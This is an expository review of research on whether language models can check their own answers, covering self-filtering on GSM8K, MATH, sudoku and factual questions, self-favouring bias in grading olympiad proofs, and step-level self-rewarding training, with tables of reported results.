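On a single problem, a rise from 60% to 69% closes 23% of the distance to a perfect score, while a rise from 98% to 99% closes half of it.

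Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no chat training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Chat models such as Llama 3.1 could have made the results harder to interpret, because their developers had already built some self-improvement into the chat training. For each problem, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once, so a single run on GSM8K produced almost 170,000 answers. Song and colleagues compared four ways of judging.

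- **Multiple choice.** The model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without explaining. The score is the probability it gives to "Correct", as a share of the probability it gives to the two labels together.
- **Binary verdict.** The model writes a justification of up to 50 words, then a verdict of correct or incorrect.
- **Scored verdict.** The model writes a similar justification, then a score from 1 to 10.
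- **Tournament.** The model compares answers in pairs, and only the winners go on to the next round.

Unlike the rubric in the self-rewarding loop, these prompts asked directly whether the answer was right.

### The results on GSM8K

The table gives the gap in percentage points for some of the models. The multiple-choice filter keeps the top fifth of the answers to each problem, the scored filter keeps answers that score at least 8, and the tournament lasts five rounds.

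| | Unfiltered accuracy | Multiple choice | Binary verdict | Scored verdict | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +4.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 26.2% | +3.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.7% | +2.4 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
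| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | +2.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4% | +4.9 | +4.0 | +3.4 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | +5.3 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7% | +6.8 | +3.3 | +2.7 | −0.4 |

Most of these models could therefore recognise some of their own errors. The gains are also about the size that the experiments in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* would have missed. Llama 2 70B gained 2.2 points in that paper by choosing among its answers, which was not statistically significant, and between 3.4 and 5.7 points here by filtering them.

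The smallest models gained less than a point when they filtered their answers using reasoned verdicts. With multiple-choice verdicts, Qwen2 0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama 2 7B gained 2.2. Song and colleagues' conclusion that small models can't improve themselves therefore holds only for reasoned verdicts. Perhaps these models could roughly tell which answers were likely to be right but could not write a useful justification.

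Multiple choice was less reliable, however. It produced some of the largest gains but lowered Qwen1.5 14B's performance by 5.6 points, while binary and scored verdicts helped every medium-sized and large model. On individual problems, reasoned verdicts tended to improve accuracy slightly, whereas multiple choice often raised or lowered it sharply.

The filters also caught different errors. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed all three filters (multiple-choice, binary and scored), Qwen2 7B gained 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 from its best single filter. Qwen2 72B gained 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 from its best single filter.

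The gap in percentage points showed no clear trend with model size. The relative gap from scored verdicts, however, grew with the computation used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. For Llama 2, this relative gap was 0.4% at 7B, 1.8% at 13B and 12.2% at 70B. For Qwen1.5, it rose from about zero at 0.5B to 15.0% at 72B, with a small dip between 4B and 7B. Song and colleagues suggested that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. They did not find this pattern in the chat versions of Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, so it may not hold for the finished chat models used in most later self-judging experiments.

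A stronger judge found more errors in the same model's answers, but the same judge had more trouble finding errors in a stronger model's answers. As a model grows, it gets better at finding errors, but its own errors also get harder to find, which may be why the gap in percentage points hardly changed.

These gains are small, given that an accurate judge could in principle remove nearly all the errors on problems that the model sometimes solves. Filtering with binary verdicts raised Qwen1.5 72B from 74.6% to 78.1%. If every problem were equally hard and the judge accepted 90% of right answers, this gain would mean that it also accepted about 74% of wrong ones. The true rate was probably lower, because filtering can't help on problems where all the answers are right or all are wrong. But the scores also suggest that the judging was lenient, since 10 out of 10 was the most common score for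 every model that Song and colleagues examined.

The original self-rewarding experiment also started from Llama 2 70B. The result for that model suggests that the experiment's first round might have gained a few points on GSM8K if it had used mathematical prompts and asked the judge about correctness.

### Why the gains run out

If training reproduces the filtered answers accurately, the model's accuracy rises by about the size of the gap. Song and colleagues repeated the filtering and training with four Qwen1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. With binary verdicts, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for larger models as for smaller ones. On MATH, this took four rounds. With multiple choice, which they tried on the 7B model, the gap disappeared after one round.

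In the first round, the 7B and 14B models gained more than the gap. Song and colleagues traced the extra points to formatting, because training had taught the models to give the final answer in the form the marking program required. A researcher who compared only accuracy before and after training would have credited self-judging with these extra points too.

The later rounds add so little because filtering removes the errors the judge can detect and leaves the rest. In the arithmetic example with an FPR of 0.6, 540 right answers and 240 wrong ones pass the filter. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will accept all 780 again, and accuracy will stay at 69%. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models judge the same answer 64 times, and the larger ones nearly always gave the same verdict, so averaging many verdicts would have changed little.

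Training also made the answers less varied. After each round, the model was more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. On some problems, the model had probably settled on a wrong answer that it accepted, and stopped producing the rare right ones. The loss of variety disappeared when Song and colleagues replaced the judge with gold labels. It remained when the 7B model's answers were judged by Qwen1.5 72B, a stronger judge that still accepted some wrong answers.

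### Tasks that should be easy to check

A model may be unable to check answers to a task even when checking them is much easier than solving it. Checking a completed sudoku grid, for example, only requires looking for repeated numbers. When Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing and Llama 3 70B lost 0.8 points. The researchers suspected that the models had seen many examples of checked mathematics in pre-training but few of checked sudoku.

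The researchers expected filtering to bring no gain on factual questions, since a model that has never learned a fact can't check it either. Qwen2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of 3,610 Natural Questions items correctly, and filtering changed accuracy by less than one point in every case. However, the published results cover only multiple-choice verdicts, which were the less reliable way of checking answers on GSM8K.

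Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can often recognise a fact as true before they can recall it. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The gap between recognition and recall usually closed with enough training, but it reopened when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because recall faded faster.

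Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in much stronger models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected an incorrect one in 88%. With p = 0.5, TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.12, the filtering formula gives an accuracy of 87% for the accepted answers. The researchers did not test filtering, and this estimate is probably too high for self-judging. They supplied the incorrect scores themselves, and GPT 5.4 might accept its own wrong guesses more often.

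They attributed the lack of a gap on Natural Questions to facts that the models had seen often enough both to recall and to recognise. This explains only part of the result, since even the largest Qwen2 model got more than half the questions wrong. Perhaps it could neither recall nor recognise most of the remaining facts, or perhaps a gap would have appeared if the models had reasoned before judging their answers.

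Recognising a fact is also different from checking a calculation. A model may have seen a basketball score often enough for the right number to look familiar, but in the coach problem neither 28 nor 26 passengers is familiar. To reject 26, the model has to correctly do the step it got wrong when it wrote the answer. More reasoning did not noticeably improve how well models verified facts either. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

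## Reasoning models judging their own mathematics

Song and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering on base models, which seldom check their work as they write. Models trained to reason at length often notice mistakes and start again before settling on an answer. This makes them better at mathematics, and usually better at marking other models' solutions, but it may leave few mistakes for a second check to find. In the largest comparison, the strongest reasoning models gained least from filtering their own answers and were most useful as judges of answers from other model families.

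### Self, same-family and cross-family checks

*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a New York University study, tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in late 2025. It counted the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as six separate families, and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 as a seventh. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Five of the nine tasks were GSM8K, the harder AIME competition for American high-school students, sudoku, logic puzzles and matrix multiplication. The other four tested knowledge and common sense.

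The judge read a question and an answer, reasoned about them and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The team then used the filtering formula to calculate what they called the verifier gain, the increase in accuracy from keeping only the accepted answers. To test whether this predicted real improvements, they paired 12 solvers with 12 judges and let each solver try up to ten times until its judge accepted an answer. The real gains followed the predicted ones, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

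| | Own answers | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, as judges get better at solving | rises | rises | falls slightly |
| Verifier gain with Qwen3 and DeepSeek judges | minimal | small | largest |

The paper plots the gains without listing their values. It reports that post-training raised average problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, post-training also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves, but it made them better at judging answers from other families.

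The team suspected that reasoning models had already checked their work. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The search doesn't establish whether the checks corrected anything, but it could help reconcile these results with those of Song and colleagues, who found that the relative benefit of self-filtering grew with pre-training. Song and colleagues used older model families, whose finished answers still contained many easily detected errors.

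However, part of the difference between self-checks and cross-family checks arises because filtering has less room to improve a strong solver's accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 50% of the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to 75%, a gain of 25 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same judge raises accuracy to 96%, a gain of 6 points. A strong model checking itself is like the second case, whereas the other families it judges include many weak solvers. Comparing gains therefore exaggerates how much worse a strong model is at judging itself than at judging others.

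The limit on answer length may add to this. The team cut off outputs at 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer. Long attempts at hard problems were probably the most likely to be discarded, which would leave reasoning models with fewer errors to filter.

The rising false acceptance rate is better evidence of a real weakness because it is calculated only over wrong answers, so it doesn't depend directly on how many there are. It could still rise because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

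### When the solver and the judge think alike

A judge should be more likely to accept a wrong answer if it shares the misunderstanding behind it. To test this, the team converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar each solver's solutions were to each judge's. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own. Across families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain.

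A second measure gave much the same result. The team calculated the probability each judge assigned to the words of a solver's answers, then subtracted that solver's average across all judges, since some text is easy for any model to predict. The false acceptance rate rose with this adjusted probability, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. As the adjusted probability rose, the gain fell across families (slope −0.183) but hardly changed within them (+0.043).

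*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a shared misreading in smaller models without long reasoning. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. When the model checked its own solution, it quoted this condition word for word, then approved a calculation that paid her for every mowing. In 41 self-checks of solutions to deliberately altered problems, the model discussed the altered condition 83% of the time but still approved the solution that misused it.

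Similarity is only one possible cause. Two strong models may write similar solutions because both are usually right, and the few mistakes they make may be too subtle for any judge to catch. Separating these explanations requires several judges to mark the same solutions.

### Marking olympiad solutions step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allows such a comparison. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models, wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which required an open-ended argument instead of a short answer. Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Models then marked the same steps without seeing a reference solution.

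Of the 200 solutions, 42 were correct throughout. The table counts a solution as accepted if the judge approved every step. The numbers of solutions are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Right solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.35% | 78.72% | 36 of 42 | 10 of 158 | 78% |
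| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.15% | 78.59% | 34 of 42 | 15 of 158 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.50% | 43.72% | 41 of 42 | 65 of 158 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.24% | 14.10% | 41 of 42 | 126 of 158 | 25% |

Keeping only the solutions that GPT-5 approves would raise the share of correct ones from 21% to 78%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, would raise it only to 25%, because it approves nearly everything. These rates combine solutions from all three models that wrote them, so they describe judging in general more than self-judging.

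The rates for wrong steps also make error detection look easier than it is. The annotators counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a judge that finds one early error can mark the rest of the solution wrong too. When Pandit and colleagues asked the models only for the first wrong step, GPT-5 found it in 62.66% of flawed solutions and Gemini in 52.53%.

### Favouring oneself or making subtler errors

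Gemini caught errors least often in its own solutions, and it accepted 92.86% of its own correct steps but only 85.09% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often, but its acceptance rate varied less from one author to another.

That could look like a bias in Gemini towards itself. But GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so those errors must be partly harder to find for any judge. A fair test of bias has to subtract this difficulty. If A_j(s) is the share of solver s's wrong steps that judge j accepts, then one can calculate

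$$\text{own-error bias} = \big[A_{\text{Gemini}}(\text{Gemini}) - A_{\text{Gemini}}(\text{GPT-5})\big] - \big[A_{\text{GPT-5}}(\text{Gemini}) - A_{\text{GPT-5}}(\text{GPT-5})\big]$$

Each bracket measures how much harder Gemini's errors are for one judge to catch than GPT-5's. If the only difference is that Gemini's errors are subtler, and equally so for both judges, the result is zero. A positive result would mean that the two judges, taken together, are more lenient towards their own errors than difficulty can explain. Pandit and colleagues compared the rates without separating leniency from difficulty in this way, so their finding about Gemini's own errors is weak evidence of self-favouring. Subtle errors are a less likely explanation for Gemini's leniency towards its own correct steps, though GPT-5's way of writing may have been harder for Gemini to follow.

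Stronger solvers don't always make subtler errors. GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 did fit the pattern. It was the weakest solver, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all the judges found its errors easiest to catch.

*Verification Mirage* separated some of these effects using questions about medical images. It compared how readily models accepted their own answers with how readily they accepted other models' answers, adjusting for other differences. Models could favour their own answers whether these were right or wrong, but on average the preference was stronger for wrong ones, so a general preference for their own answers can't explain the whole effect. It is not known whether mathematical errors produce a bias of similar size.

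Encouragingly, Pandit and colleagues also found that all three models generally judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly. This is easy to achieve. A judge that approves every step agrees with the annotators on all the right ones, so its score equals the share solved correctly. To beat that score, a model only needs to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

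### Newer models

More recent models still accept many flawed proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians marked 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation also agreed sufficiently with the mathematicians'.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation |
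|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

These proofs were unusually hard to judge because Kong and colleagues kept those on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts. The results therefore don't show that newer models are worse judges than GPT-5.

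Models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more invalid ones. The rank correlation across eleven models was 0.784, but it was based on only 31 problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 was a clear exception. Models that could avoid a kind of error also didn't always notice it when judging proofs. Faulty reasoning and incomplete arguments accounted for 28 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, but 99 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict about minor omissions or notation.

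In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the average of the accuracies on valid and invalid proofs ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the prompt could lower GPT-5.2's result by 27.3%, so results from one prompt are weak evidence of how a judge will perform with another. Neither study of proofs compares a model's verdicts on its own work with those on other models' work.

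*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) tested self-judging on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one. At least one solution was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that its choices recovered 36% of the possible improvement, which implies a starting accuracy of about 35% and a gain of about 7 points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement. Both models could therefore tell some of their right answers from wrong ones.

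Jain concluded that the gap between finding and choosing a right answer widens as models get stronger, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge from another family raised the score by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These differences amount to three problems and two problems, respectively, so either could be due to chance.

The same weakness appears outside mathematics. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working through a computer's command line tried to check their results in 99.53% of cases, but many wrong results passed their checks.

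### Checking each answer many times

The best evidence for self-checking comes from work that uses much more computation for it. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and judge each one repeatedly. A solution's score was the average of its verdicts. If several solutions scored within 0.05 of the best, the model compared them in pairs to choose the winner.

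| Problems solved | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Repeated self-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

The lead over choosing the most common answer could be chance on MATH, where it was seven problems, and on AIME, where the test had only 15 problems. The lead on LiveBench reasoning, a set of logic problems, is so large that it is unlikely to be chance. Each result comes from a single run because the method requires so many checks. The scaling experiments used 50 checks for each of 200 solutions, or 10,000 per problem.

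On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The right solution scored 0.98 and the most common wrong answer scored 0.36. Another wrong answer had the second-highest score, 0.76.

Those scores may explain why repeated checks didn't help in *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues took up to 16 quick verdicts on each step from gpt-oss-20B, a small open reasoning model, and found that the majority verdict was no better than a single one. A majority vote would have approved both the solution that scored 0.98 and the one that scored 0.76, whereas the average ranks the correct one first. Longer reasoning worked better. On a combined measure of accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.46 with low reasoning effort to 74.64 with high effort.

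Comparing solutions also helps, because the point where they diverge shows the judge where to look for a mistake. Zhao and colleagues also found it useful to rewrite a solution as a formal proof before judging it. They described leading models' ability to check solutions without such help as remarkably weak.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had no special training in long reasoning, so these gains don't contradict the small ones that reasoning models get from a single extra check. With repeated self-checks, it solved one more AIME problem than o1-Preview, an early reasoning model, was reported to solve in a single attempt. Checking its solutions repeatedly after writing them may have partly replaced the checking that reasoning models do as they write.

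### How good a judge needs to be

Nearly all the judges in these experiments do better than chance, in that they accept a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. But a model that can write several answers can also pick the most common one, so a filter is useful only if it does better than picking the most common one.

Agrawal and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to overrule a vote. Its likelihood ratio, the share of right answers it accepts divided by its false acceptance rate, must satisfy

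$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{\text{odds that the most common answer is right}}{\text{odds that the alternative is right}}$$

Three small models without long reasoning answered GSM8K problems four times each. An answer that appeared three times was right 77.8% of the time, and one that appeared once was right 9.7% of the time. The odds of being right are therefore about 3.5 and 0.11, so the judge needs a ratio above 32.4 to justify choosing the single answer. If the answers split 2–1–1, it needs a ratio above 9.7 to choose one of the single answers. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 is enough.

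When the models judged their own answers, the ratio was only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. A ratio of 1.6 would raise the chance that a random answer is correct from 50% to 62%, but it is too low to justify overruling any vote except a tie. Self-judging lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH compared with voting. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, the ratios were 47.5 and 11.8, and accuracy rose by 5.0 and 5.9 points. That judge was larger, came from another model family and had been trained to reason, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences.

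Preference training can use a comparison only when the judge gives the two proofs different verdicts. Suppose GPT-5.5 judges a valid and an invalid proof of the same problem independently, at the rates Kong and colleagues measured. It would accept only the valid proof 58% of the time and only the invalid one 6% of the time, so about 9% of the resulting pairs would be mislabeled. The other comparisons would be ties. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates, 61% of comparisons would be ties, but only about 6% of the pairs would be mislabeled. A lenient judge therefore doesn't necessarily mislabel more pairs, although more of its comparisons end in ties.

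These estimates are probably too favourable to self-judging. Valid proofs come more often from easy problems, so a judge may look accurate overall while struggling to pick the better of two attempts at the same hard problem. The estimates also treat the judge's errors as independent, which is doubtful when a model judges its own proofs, because it may repeat the mistakes it made in writing them.

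*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) provides direct evidence that self-judged data can be good enough for training. It trained Qwen3-4B on the model's own answers after the model had filtered them. The best results came from using eight answers per problem, the largest number tried, and the strictest self-checking. Accuracy rose by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME, equivalent to solving three more of its 30 problems, and by 6.7 points on HMMT, another school competition. Qwen3 is one of the model families that gained least from a single self-check in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, but here performance generally improved with more answers and stricter checking, which suggests that the model's verdicts had some useful information about correctness.

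## Teaching a model to grade mathematical steps

Yuan and colleagues blamed their flat mathematics score on training prompts with few reasoning tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran the same loop on mathematics questions only. Accuracy still changed little when the model scored whole answers. When it compared single steps instead, its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by four to five points over three rounds. But the model had learned to compare steps from human labels and a stronger model before the loop began. Three other projects in which a model grades its own work also gave the judge an outside signal, each at a different point in training.

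### How the judge learned

The experiment used the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a base model trained heavily on mathematics. Before any self-judging, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on examples of solving and judging. The solving examples were 28,889 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of problems. OpenAI's o1 had divided these solutions into numbered steps.

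No public set of step comparisons existed, so the experimenters made one.

1. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on PRM800K, a collection of solution steps that people had marked right or wrong. The result was a process reward model, which estimates how likely a step is to be right, given the question and the earlier steps.
2. A language model searched for solutions by trying several next steps at each point, and the process reward model picked the best and the worst.
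3. o1 compared the two steps in both orders and explained its verdicts.
4. The experimenters kept a pair only if o1 chose the same step both times and the process reward model agreed.

This produced 4,679 comparisons, of which 500 served as a test. The 7B model chose the preferred step in 57.2% of the test pairs before training and 92.8% afterwards. The 72B model improved from 73.4% to 95.6%. The test was fairly easy because it included only pairs on which both teachers agreed, and each pair compared the best candidate with the worst.

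In the three rounds of self-judged training that followed, neither model's judging score moved by more than 1.2 points, or six comparisons. Zhang and colleagues saw a slight dip and then a recovery, which they attributed to the models' growing mathematical ability, but changes this small could easily be chance. Nearly all of the measured judging ability came from the teachers.

### From six candidates to one pair

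With the judge in place, the model built each solution one step at a time.

1. It wrote six candidates for the next step.
2. It compared the candidates in pairs, and each candidate's score was the number of comparisons it won.
3. The candidates with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair.
4. The best candidate joined the solution, and the model moved on to the next step.
5. If all six scores were equal, the model discarded the previous step along with its pair and tried that step again.

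DPO then trained the model on the pairs. The loss has the usual form, but the log-ratio covers only the step in question:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(\text{best}) - h(\text{worst})\,]\big), \qquad h(s) = \log\frac{p(s \mid \text{question, earlier steps})}{p_0(s \mid \text{question, earlier steps})}$$

In the coach problem, suppose the model has correctly worked out that 42 passengers are on board after the first stop. Of its six candidates for the next step, four take a third of 42 and two mistakenly take a third of 48. If the judge spots the mistake, every correct step beats both wrong ones, and a wrong step can beat only the other wrong step, so the best candidate is correct and the worst is wrong. Both continue the same solution, so the pair isolates the mistake. If the pair were whole answers, DPO would also make the losing answer's correct first step less likely.

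Many pairs probably contain no mistake. After the initial training, the 72B model solved about 76% of MATH problems in an average of 8.4 steps. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, each would be correct about 97% of the time, and all six candidates would be correct about 82% of the time. In those cases, the model can learn from the pair only which of two correct steps the judge prefers.

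The solutions did change in style over the three rounds. The 72B model's answers to MATH problems went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew 58% longer. Total length rose by only about 4%, so the model was mostly fitting the same amount of working into fewer, longer steps. Zhang and colleagues thought this was partly because of the judge's preferences.

### What the three rounds added

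For comparison, the experimenters also ran the loop with whole answers, which the model scored using Yuan and colleagues' five-point rubric. M2 used 400 mathematics questions, M3 used 800 and M4 used 1,200. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| | Base model | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, scoring whole answers | 36.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
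| 7B, comparing steps | 36.1% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, scoring whole answers | 48.6% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, comparing steps | 48.6% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supervised training, before the model had judged anything for training. In the step version, supervised training accounts for 15.2 points of the 7B model's 19.6-point gain and 7.3 of the 72B model's 12.0. Some of that gain probably came from formatting. The 7B base model scored 51.7% on MATH here, but Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, measured 65.4% for the same model on a 500-problem subset. They noticed that it often wrote long Python programs, which could leave the reasoning incomplete.

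The gains after M1 depend heavily on two small competition tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, but each counts for as much in the average as GSM8K or MATH. One AIME problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points and the overall average by more than half a point.

| Change from M1 to M4 | GSM8K | MATH | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
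| 7B, whole answers | +0.1 | +1.2 | +2.3 | 0.0 | +1 problem | 0 |
| 7B, steps | +0.3 | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.7 | +2 problems | +4 problems |
| 72B, whole answers | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +2.2 | −1 problem | −2 problems |
| 72B, steps | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3 problems | +5 problems |

Eight competition problems account for about four fifths of the 72B model's 4.7-point gain from comparing steps. The whole-answer version's drop from 58.5% to 55.8% in the last round is due to six problems. On the four larger benchmarks alone, comparing steps raised the average by about 2.5 points for the 7B model and 1.3 for the 72B model. Scoring whole answers raised it by 0.9 and 0.2 points, respectively.

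The 7B model's result on MATH is the most convincing. Its score rose from 69.5% to 73.3%, a gain of about 190 correct answers on the 5,000 test questions and nearly six standard errors by the paired estimate. With whole answers, the rise was less than two standard errors. The 72B model's gains of about one point on GSM8K and MATH could each be due to chance. The paper gives a single figure for each version, so the variation between training runs is also unknown.

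A shortage of mathematics prompts therefore can't fully explain the flat score in the original experiment. Here every prompt was mathematical, and the whole-answer loop raised one model's average by only 1.2 points and lowered the other's by 1.3. But this version kept the original rubric, which gave no point for correctness, and that may also have limited improvement.

The result also doesn't show that judging single steps caused the improvement. The two versions differed in the rubric, the judging examples, and whether the judge gave scores or made comparisons. They probably also differed in the amount of training data, because a question yields at most one pair of whole answers, while an eight-step solution can yield eight pairs of steps. If both versions used the same questions, the step version had several times as many pairs.

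The judge was also useful without further training. Zhang and colleagues had the 72B model choose the best of six candidates at every step while answering test questions. With this method, M1 scored 79.1% on MATH and 94.5% on GSM8K, compared with 76.6% and 93.7% for M4 answering directly. Letting the judge pick each step therefore helped more on both tests than three rounds of training on its choices, although it takes far more computation per answer. M4 also improved when it chose its steps this way, reaching 79.3% on MATH, so the judge could still improve answers after three rounds of training.

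### Scores against comparisons

Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because they doubted that a model could reliably score a long solution. They tested both scoring and comparison with GPT-4o in an appendix.

| | Comparing two steps | Scoring a whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of verdicts | 84% | 72% |
| Agreement with people | 88% | 32% |

The two agreement figures are far apart, but they have different baselines. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so guessing would match people about half the time, while a score out of five has six possible values. If agreement means giving exactly the same score, a judge could also score every solution one point too high and still rank them correctly, which is all preference training needs.

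The test also changed both the amount of text and the form of the verdict. Having GPT-4o compare whole solutions, or score single steps, would show which matters more. Because GPT-4o was not one of the models being trained, the figures support the general design but don't measure how well Qwen2.5-Math judged its own work.

### Gold labels in self-rewarding correction

Xiong and colleagues used self-judging to decide when a model should revise an answer. Their model solves a problem, checks its solution and labels it right or wrong, then tries again if the label is "wrong". Although they call the method "self-rewarding", they use these labels only to guide the model while it answers, not to compute the training reward.

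To create training examples, the team had the base model write 50 solutions to each problem and check each one eight times. They kept one check that agreed with the gold label. Next, they told the model that its solution was wrong, even when it was right, and asked for a revision. The final 32,000 examples included wrong solutions that the model flagged and then corrected, right solutions that it approved, and right solutions that it wrongly flagged but that were still correct after revision.

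Gold labels are used to select the checks, to select the revisions, and to reward correct final answers in a later stage of reinforcement learning. The model generated all the text, but the gold labels determined which of its verdicts it was trained on. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

| | First answer | Final answer | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
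| Base model, prompted to correct itself | 65.4% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| After training on the examples | 72.6% | 77.2% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 75.8% | 80.2% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-checks | 79.4% | 79.4% | – | – |

Training helped mainly by keeping the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. When asked to correct itself, the base model did this to 15.4% of all its answers, and the trained model to only 0.4%. The share of answers changed from wrong to right grew by much less.

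On MATH-500, the finished model beat the version without self-checks by four problems, which could be due to chance. Its lead was larger on two harder tests, scoring 43.4% against 39.5% on OlympiadBench and 38.4% against 33.1% on Minerva Math.

Even after all this training with gold labels, the model graded its own answers too leniently. On MATH-500 it recognised 98.6% of its right answers but only 47.6% of its wrong ones. It recognised 39.3% of its wrong answers on OlympiadBench and 32.4% on Minerva Math. Reinforcement learning did not improve these rates for wrong answers, which were 47.7%, 45.9% and 36.1% before that stage. This is understandable, because the reward depended on the final answer. A model that solves the problem on its first attempt and approves the result earns full reward without having to detect a mistake.

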